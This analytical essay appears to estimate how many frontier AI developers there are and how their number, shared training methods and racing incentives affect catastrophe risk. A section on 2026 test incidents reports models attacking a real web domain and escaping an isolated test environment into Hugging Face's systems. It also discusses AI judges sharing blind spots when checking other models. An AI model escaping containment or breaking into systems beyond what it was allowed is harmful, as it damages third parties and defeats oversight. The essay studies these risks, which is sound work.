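|---|---|---|---|---|---|
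| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 1 | 1 | No data | 0 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Google | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

A range of three to six developers fits the six-month column from 2024 onwards and the compute count. It doesn't fit 2023, when OpenAI was alone, and it is too low if developers a year behind still matter. The membership also changes. The six developers at the end of 2024 included Microsoft, whose small Phi-4 model scored just above the cut-off, but neither Alibaba nor Moonshot. Anthropic missed the three-month test at the end of 2025 by 0.03 points, so the count for that date could easily be three.

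### Which count fits which competitors

The rivals relevant to the pressure to cut safety are those that could soon take the lead or the leader's customers. A cut-off of three to six months seems about right, and *AI 2027* likewise places OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. But counting developers by scores alone can miss a rival with the means to catch up. At the end of 2025, Meta's best model was more than fifteen months behind the record, so Meta failed even the twelve-month test, although it had the fourth-largest fleet of chips. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind. Counting developers by compute would have given better warning that Meta could catch up.

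The chance that at least one developer fails depends on how many can build something dangerous, including those behind the leaders. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, the number of developers past that level can only grow while they keep improving. One developer had reached o1's score at the end of 2024, eight had a year later, and twelve had by September 2026. Nothing suggests that o1 itself reached a dangerous level, but the same spread would follow a model that did. The number of developers past a fixed level can reach twelve while the number near the record stays at five.

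An agreement to slow down needs to include the developers that could overtake its members while it lasts. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped in September 2026 and the six developers behind them had kept their pace, they would have caught up in about half a year. The relevant count was therefore closer to eight than to two.

Firms adopting AI need a supplier whose model is good enough, and for a freight company a year-old model may be. The twelve-month count, or Akimitsu's usage figure of about nine, therefore suits them better than a count of record holders. The ideal measure would be each developer's share of business spending on AI, and the revenue comparison suggests that this spending is more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter.

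The count is much simpler when the rivals are states. Akimitsu's index for 2026, weighted by the nationality of the organisations that release frontier models, is about 5,539. This gives an effective number of 1.8 countries, down from 3.4 in 2023. The flash war and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* require only two rival states. The American officials in Christiano's story fear falling behind China, but China has actually trailed the United States, by no more than fourteen months up to the end of 2025.

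## Why the field is small and what could change that

Training a model near the frontier costs about the same whether a thousand or a billion people use it. A newcomer has to raise that money before it has any customers, while the leaders can use revenue from the customers they already have. Several newcomers have raised enough since 2023, but training costs have risen so fast that the same approach may not work again.

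### What a newcomer has to pay for

OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra's study of the economics of AI models, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million and found that spending on frontier training had roughly tripled every year. Developers also pay for the experiments that lead up to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

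OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If half of that goes to research and training, as it did in 2025, they will cost around $25 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends as much every four days as it did in all of 2023.

Chips and power also take time to arrive. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* estimated that a one-gigawatt site needs at least nine months of construction and two or three more to install the chips. The leaders therefore order years ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic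 signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Even so, the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rich newcomer could still bid for the rest.

Sales of current models help pay for the next ones, and two developers make most of those sales. Epoch AI (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two earn 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Meta.

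By a rough calculation, this revenue could support two frontier developers. Suppose that half of the $105 billion is left after every cost except research computing, and that staying at the frontier takes $25 billion a year of research computing. The remaining $52 billion would cover that for two developers. The half is a guess, and including Google's sales would raise the total, but a field of five still seems to need money from elsewhere. Google and Meta have advertising profits, and SpaceXAI has a parent company in the rocket business. OpenAI and Anthropic together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, so they need investors.

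The last obstacle is staff. Korinek and Vipra point out that people take years to learn this work and prefer employers with the most computing power. Newcomers have to hire from the leaders and pay a premium. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally courted top researchers with very large pay packages. Meta's return to near the frontier within months suggests that money solves this problem faster than the other obstacles, at least for a company that already has the chips.

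### The argument that the market tends towards one or two suppliers

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. If developing a model costs F and each answer to a user costs c, one developer can supply Q answers for F + cQ. Two developers that split the customers together spend 2F + cQ, so the second adds F to the total cost without adding any answers.

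Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), when GPT-4 had no close rival. They thought the most advanced developers might need to be regulated like public utilities. A year later they were less sure. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

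Korinek and Vipra worried that rising training costs would reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They couldn't say whether costs or the market would grow faster. So far the market has grown faster. OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, while their combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and has grown faster still in 2026. But most of the new revenue went to those two developers, so it did little to support others.

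A 2024 study for the research organisation RAND by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, tests for natural monopoly using several criteria besides economies of scale. One is that firms' products are much the same. This was close to true in late 2024, when users comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models could expect to prefer OpenAI's only about 55 percent of the time.

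Another criterion is that the costs are sunk, meaning a firm can't get its money back by leaving. A trained model loses its value quickly because the lead changes so often, but a developer that falls behind can rent its chips to a rival. That makes entering less risky and leaving easier.

### The case against natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that training is expensive and running a model is cheap, but argue that whether AI is a natural monopoly depends on how large the training cost is compared with demand. Their example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion. One developer would spend $6 billion to meet that demand, and two would spend $7 billion between them, about 17 percent more. Customers might gladly pay the difference to have a choice of supplier.

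The example counts a single training run and leaves out the research behind it. With $25 billion for research and training and $25 billion for serving customers, one developer would spend $50 billion, while two would spend $75 billion between them, or 50 percent more. On 2026 figures, natural monopoly is a more serious possibility than the example suggests if the second developer has to repeat the first one's research.

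Goldstein and Salib think a leading developer's monopoly usually doesn't last. They cite research by Epoch AI which found that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, excluding earlier research. A developer willing to stay slightly behind the leader can therefore offer a good model at a low price.

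The cost of following the leaders depends on how far behind the follower is. If leaders' spending on training triples each year while the cost of a given capability halves every eight months, then when a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, matching its model of six months ago costs about $340 million and matching its model of a year ago costs about $120 million. Many organisations could afford to be a year behind, but being six months behind would remain expensive.

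Followers can save more by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by building on published parameters. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta trained Muse Spark partly with Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight models. In theory, developers that learn from others should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. Epoch AI checked the accounts of two Chinese developers and found this larger share at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

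Open-weight releases give newcomers a starting point, but they also take away customers who would have paid. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set off a 92 percent drop in Chinese model prices in 2024. A developer selling at such low prices needs a backer that doesn't expect a quick profit, which could be a state. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

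The two sides come closest to agreeing on user data. In social media, each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI progress now depends more on the practice environments that engineers build than on text from users, and Korinek and Vipra also think such network effects are much weaker in AI.

Korinek and Vipra are more concerned about a feedback loop in research, in which the developer with the best internal models improves them fastest and extends its lead. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If the agents help research as much as this growth suggests, the loop may have begun, but the top developer's lead was still short in September.

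### Who has entered and who has left

Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in March 2023. Within seventeen months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. They took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the field. In 2026 the company agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year in total. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which was about half of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI remains in the field and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but it now earns money from a rival's success.

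Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai fared worse. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively made deals with them that Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer gets the people without formally buying the company. They think an important reason for the deals was that the start-ups realised how few developers the market could support. Google had already merged its two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Meta fell more than a year behind before its return in 2026.

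Most of the recent entrants near the frontier are Chinese. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are all within a year of the record. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models in August. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January.

### A forecast from June 2025

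*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* predicted that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have frontier training computing power in 2026. It defined that as one linked system of 400,000 Nvidia chips, equal to about a million H100s, at a cost of $35 billion to $45 billion. It listed Anthropic, Meta and xAI as plausible and no other contenders, apart from a tiny chance that Huawei would supply enough chips to a Chinese company.

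The list still looks accurate. Epoch AI named the same five as probably the most compute-rich developers at the end of 2025, though it knows little about the internal efforts of Microsoft and Amazon. By its central estimates, all but SpaceXAI had about a million H100-equivalents or more. These totals span many sites and include chips that serve customers, so they don't prove that each developer had a single system of the required size.

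The post was too cautious about Anthropic, which has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. It questioned whether xAI could raise $30 billion or more for a 2026 system, but didn't predict that xAI would rent out data center capacity.

The post would have done worse as a forecast of who would be near the frontier. In September 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were within six months of the record, though as far as outsiders know, neither had computing power on this scale. A list of the largest chip fleets is therefore a better guide to who can set records than to who can follow closely.

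### Whether Chinese developers can stay close

Revenue is the Chinese developers' main weakness. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading firms' combined revenue is a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's. Using the August figure of $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, that comes to around $10 billion, or an average of less than $2 billion per Chinese firm.

When Zhipu and MiniMax went public, each was losing over $10 for every $1 it earned. By The Decoder's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together burn roughly 40 cents for each dollar of revenue. The Asia Society reports that ordinary chatbots and text services earn little within China, so growth depends increasingly on customers abroad, and foreign governments could block those sales.

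Lower costs make it easier to develop frontier AI in China. An AI engineer there earns about $57,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026), far less than in the United States. Some firms, including Alibaba, can also fund AI development with money from their other businesses.

Chips may be the harder limit, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If that is accurate, Chinese chips are good enough for a large training run, but it is still unclear whether China can make enough of them for several developers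 to train at OpenAI's scale.

Consolidation within China is likely. Alex Yao of JPMorgan, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's AI 'hundred model' war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says* (2026), expects the field of a hundred models to shrink to a smaller group of globally competitive firms. He gives no number, but two or three survivors would still leave more frontier developers worldwide than the American leaders alone.

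### What would move the count

The published forecasts describe conditions but give no probabilities for any particular number of developers. Counting those within six months of the record, there were five in September 2026.

The field could shrink to one or two developers if the leaders came to absorb most of the world's AI computing power. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the total and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent within five. The feedback loop in research could produce the same result sooner. But Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and rents much of it to others, including Anthropic. The field would therefore shrink to two only if Google fell well behind in research or decided that renting out chips pays better than competing.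 Google could fall behind quickly if the feedback loop is strong, but it seems unlikely to stop competing while it can afford to do both.

The number of frontier developers would stay at three to six if present conditions lasted. That would require investors and parent companies to keep covering losses, and frontier spending to keep rising so fast that most followers couldn't afford to stay within six months of the leaders. A few Chinese developers would also need foreign customers or state money. This seems the most likely outcome for the next two or three years, mainly because Google, Meta and the Chinese state can afford to continue without a profit from AI models.

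More than ten developers could be close to the record if the frontier slowed down. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders have absorbed the computing power available from others, they could keep quadrupling their own each year only if world spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A commenter on the June 2025 forum post also doubts that anyone will build a $500 billion training system for 2029 or 2030 without a major technical advance. If the leaders' spending levelled off while the cost of a given capability kept falling, organisations now a year behind could close much of the gap. Government funding for national developers or a large supply of Chinese chips could also increase the number of developers near the frontier. But a slowdown might make investors give up on the weaker developers, leaving fewer organisations to catch up.

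## Shared causes of failure and the chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose each frontier developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years. If developers fail independently, the probability that three of them all avoid causing one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. That leaves a 14 percent chance that at least one fails. For n independent developers that each fail with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

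If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 26 percent with six developers and 64 percent with twenty. The 5 percent is only an example, since nobody has measured the real figure. If each developer's chance is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of developers. At half a percent each, the total is about 1.5 percent with three developers and 3 percent with six. If each developer's chance is large, adding developers raises the total by a smaller proportion because catastrophe is already likely. At 50 percent each, the total is about 88 percent with three developers and 98 percent with six.

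The formula assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. This fits an AI system that escapes its developer and can't be stopped, but it fits the production web poorly, because no single company's mistake causes the catastrophe in that scenario. The formula also holds p fixed as n changes, although rivals may make one another more or less careful.

Giving every developer the same p also hides the differences between them. If four careful developers each have a 1 percent risk of failure and a careless one has a 20 percent risk, the chance that at least one fails is 23 percent. That chance falls to 22 percent if a careful developer quits, but to 4 percent if the careless one does. In a field this small, who the developers are can matter much more than whether there are four or five of them.

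### When the most optimistic developer decides

Some dangerous steps are deliberate. For example, a developer might publish the parameters of a model that all its rivals consider too dangerous to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such steps happen too often even if everyone wants only the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

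In their model, a step has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent estimates the value with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then takes the step only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. By the at-least-one formula, the chance that somebody takes the step is 40 percent with three agents, 50 percent with four and 65 percent with six.

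The agents' estimates are right on average, but the highest is usually too high, and it alone determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

Only developers able to take a harmful step count toward this chance. Twelve developers had matched the capability of OpenAI's o1 by September 2026. If such a step needed only that capability, the chance that at least one of twelve agents in the model would take it is 87 percent.

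Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of a step's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad steps are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If four agents all use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them takes the harmful step falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, also argues that people mistake the curse for a flaw in any group of agents.

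The correction is harder for real developers because each would have to know roughly how many others could take the step and trust them to be equally cautious. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month has little reason to hold back alone.

Bostrom and his co-authors also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this historical record its main argument. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. Societies could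 recover from most of the gambles in the historical record, so it offers little reassurance about AI if the worst mistake there is irreversible.

In the model, the agents' errors are independent. If four developers relied on the same misleading evidence and made the same error, either all or none of them would act, and the chance of the harmful step would go back to 16 percent.

### Adding a common cause

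Accidents can also have a shared cause, such as an unnoticed flaw in a training method that every developer uses. Let q be the probability that such a cause makes every developer fail together, and let p be the probability that a developer fails for reasons of its own. The world avoids catastrophe only if no shared failure occurs and no developer fails on its own, so with n developers the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

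Adding a common cause on top of the existing risks hardly changes the effect of the number of developers, n. If each developer's own chance of failure, p, and the chance of the common cause, q, are both 5 percent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 19 percent with three developers and 30 percent with six. The difference is 11.6 points, compared with 12.2 points without the common cause.

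The table shows the chance that at least one developer fails when each developer's total risk stays at 5 percent but part of it moves from separate causes to the common one. Keeping the total fixed makes the effect of correlation clearer.

| Common cause (q) | 3 developers | 6 developers | 20 developers | Added by going from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 64.2% | 12 points |
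| 1% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 56.6% | 10 points |
| 2.5% | 9.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% | 7 points |
| 4% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 22.1% | 3 points |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |

If half of each developer's risk is shared, the chance that at least one of six developers fails is about the same as it would be for three and a half independent developers. If all of the risk is shared, the number of developers doesn't affect that chance.

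Correlation lowers the chance of catastrophe in this table only because one failure is enough to cause it. Suppose instead that the other developers could contain a rogue system, perhaps by using their own models to find it and shut it down. Catastrophe would then require every developer to fail. With three independent developers, the chance of that is 1 in 8,000, but it rises to about 1 in 40 if half of the risk is shared. Additional independent developers therefore increase the risk of catastrophe unless somebody can stop a rogue system, in which case they reduce it.

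*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with this kind of correlation. If each firm's product has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe and the two risks are independent, there is a 9.75 percent chance that at least one is unsafe and a 0.25 percent chance that both are. With a correlation of 0.5, these chances become 7.4 and 2.6 percent.

But in their model, correlation also makes firms more likely to launch too early. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market if a safe rival arrives later. Launching first matters less if the rival's product is unsafe, since testing may keep that product off the market anyway. The more alike the two products are, the more likely a firm with a safe product is to face a safe rival, and the more it can gain by launching first. Similar technology could therefore raise p while reducing the effect of n.

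But Choi and colleagues also find that if the products are similar, both firms may prefer to wait, because one firm's launch shows the other whether its own product is safe. This information is useful only because firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which they could not do after an irreversible catastrophe.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The best measurements of correlation between developers concern ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer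 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy mattered more. In the set of 71, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. Two models from different companies would agree an estimated 74 percent of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Frontier developers make the most accurate models, so this suggests that their models may share weaknesses.

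Kim and his co-authors also simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20 percent of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently at random. By the at-least-one formula, 20 percent is about the rate expected from five or six independent firms. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because careful human recruiters would also agree about many unsuitable applicants.

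Models from different developers also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three of the leading developers, on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually 0.1 to 0.3. The true difference may be smaller, because the human figure comes from earlier research and some overlap is unavoidable when an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

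Wrong answers in a quiz are very different from a loss of control, and the results matter for safety mainly because developers use models to check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, which inflates the scores of weaker models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people will take agreement among several AI checkers as confirmation, even if the checkers share a blind spot. A developer that asked a rival's model to look for dangerous behaviour in its own model would get a less independent check than it expected.

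### Ties between the developers

Similar training methods are the most direct way for developers to share a dangerous flaw. Developers learn from one another's published work, and some train on the outputs or parameters of rival models, as Meta did with Alibaba's Qwen. Staff also take methods with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and new developers still recruit from the leading ones. But staff who move can also bring good safety practices, so these ties may lower each developer's risk while making the remaining risks more similar.

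Investment links the companies too. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI. A shared investor could press two developers for a quick return at the same time, or it could just as well prefer that neither take a risk that would ruin both. It is hard to tell from ownership alone which is more likely.

Developers also share hardware. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*, Anthropic's agreements include up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic also rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks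 $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029. SpaceX therefore supplies both Google and Anthropic and competes with them.

When developers rent computing hardware from the same company, a single security hole could let a thief or a rogue model reach several developers' systems. How serious this risk is depends on whether they use the same machines. Elon Musk said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 partly because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Sharing hardware doesn't make models behave alike, so it seems much less likely than shared training methods to make several developers lose control of their models together.

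### The test incidents of 2026

Developers also use the same outside evaluators. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that the evaluator Irregular was running for the developers. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

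Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the breaches to one evaluation scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's data. Irregular's engineers made up a company name that happened to match a real web domain. They had also left internet access on by mistake, although the models' instructions described a simulation. In a few runs, models attacked the real domain.

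Anthropic reported its case on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta reported theirs within a week, and Google confirmed its case in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then described all four as the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Anyone who had treated the announcements as four independent failures would have overestimated how much they showed about each developer.

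The incidents show that a common cause can reach four of the five largest American developers at once, but also that a shared cause needn't make everyone fail together. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose a flawed test goes wrong in exactly 1 run in 10,000 and each developer's models go through it 3,000 times. One developer then has a 26 percent chance of at least one breach, and four developers have a 70 percent chance of at least one breach among them. The number of developers can therefore still have a large effect on the risk from a common flaw of this kind, because each one adds more runs.

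Constantin argues that the breaches came from one misconfigured test, not from four laboratories losing control, and so reflect how laboratories manage suppliers rather than what their models can do. This is right about the cause, but models from four developers all attacked the real site when they had the opportunity, which suggests that they share some capabilities and tendencies. Irregular says that most frontier models would have found the site easy to exploit. The models were also following the exercise as they understood it, and Anthropic found no evidence that its own models had pursued independent goals. The breaches are therefore weak evidence that different developers' models would share a hidden aim.

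Nobody outside the companies can calculate a correlation from these cases, because that would require the number of runs for each developer and the number of developers whose models went through the same test without a breach. When asked whether other clients were affected, Irregular declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its later account gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the security news site The Record that the account contained "a lot of marketing spin".

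Other failures that year had other causes. Hamit (2026) explains in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that, in a separate OpenAI test, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment and get into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also reported an incident at a second outside evaluator. The 2026 failures therefore include both shared and separate ones, but there are too few of either to estimate p or q, and all were far less serious than the catastrophes that p and q describe.

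One advantage of a shared supplier is that a single repair protects all its customers. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them. But people noticed the containment flaw because models broke into real systems. If an evaluator's tests failed to detect a dangerous capability, several developers could release models with the same problem, and there would be no breach to reveal it.

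## A simple race in which the number of teams sets the safety level

The at-least-one formula holds each developer's risk fixed as the number of developers changes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the number of teams affects each team's risk. Only one team finishes, so extra teams don't add places where an accident could start. They affect the risk only by changing how careful each team chooses to be. *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

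### The set-up

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

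A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest one if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all. If μ is 10, recklessness rarely changes the order of finish.

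Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the Nash equilibrium for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. In 2013 Armstrong's group thought AI research was close to the first case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

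- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. This figure is the same for any number of teams. With more rivals, somebody is more likely to be just ahead, but the team is less likely to be near the front itself.
- Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is therefore es × ε/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The team wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

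In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If en is no larger than μ, every team chooses full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Adding teams to the race doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it lowers the expected loss, so each team has less reason to be careful. A team's own carelessness can hurt it only when it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a sixth of the time with six.

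Enmity and the number of teams also appear only as a product, en, so halving enmity would improve safety as much as halving the number of teams. For example, six teams with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as safe as three teams with an enmity of 1.

### When teams know their own capability, or everybody's

A team that knows only its own capability x can choose its safety level based on x. It wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). Balancing the same gain and loss gives a safety level of x/T, where T = en − e + 1. Any team whose capability is at least T chooses full safety. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

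The chance of disaster is (T/μ)^n ÷ (n + 1) if μ is at least T, and 1 − μn ÷ ((n + 1)T) if μ is smaller.

When every team's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two strongest teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

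Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is at least e, the chance is higher than this formula gives by (μ − e)^(n + 1) ÷ (e(n + 1)μ^n), because a gap larger than e can't raise safety above 1.

### What going from three teams to six adds

The table applies these formulas to a harsh case. With e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice as much as any team could gain from recklessness.

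| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first column, going from three teams to six adds 33 points of risk, and further teams could add at most another 33, because safety in the formula halves whenever the number of teams doubles. In the other two columns, going from three to six adds about 21 and 19 points, and further teams could add up to 29 and 28. If the real race resembled this case, going from three developers to six would raise risk about as much as going from six to a very large number.

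Information makes the race more dangerous in every row up to six teams. "Racing to the Precipice" calls this an information hazard, a harm caused by people knowing something true. Frontier developers probably now fall between the last two columns, because benchmark scores show roughly where each released model stands, but unreleased models stay private. If so, what they have learned about one another since 2013 has raised the risk more in a small field than in a large one.

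None of these percentages is a forecast. Nobody has measured e or μ for real developers, and both greatly affect the answer.

### When more teams make the race safer

The next table uses the same formulas with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, so that teams are less hostile and capability counts for much more than recklessness.

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
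|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 6 | 0% | 1.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| 20 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

When teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two. The most capable team wins, and a disaster is possible only if that team's capability is below a threshold T, which means every team is below T. With two teams, T is 1.5 and the chance that both are below it is 9 percent. With five, T is 3 and the chance that all are below it is 7.8 percent.

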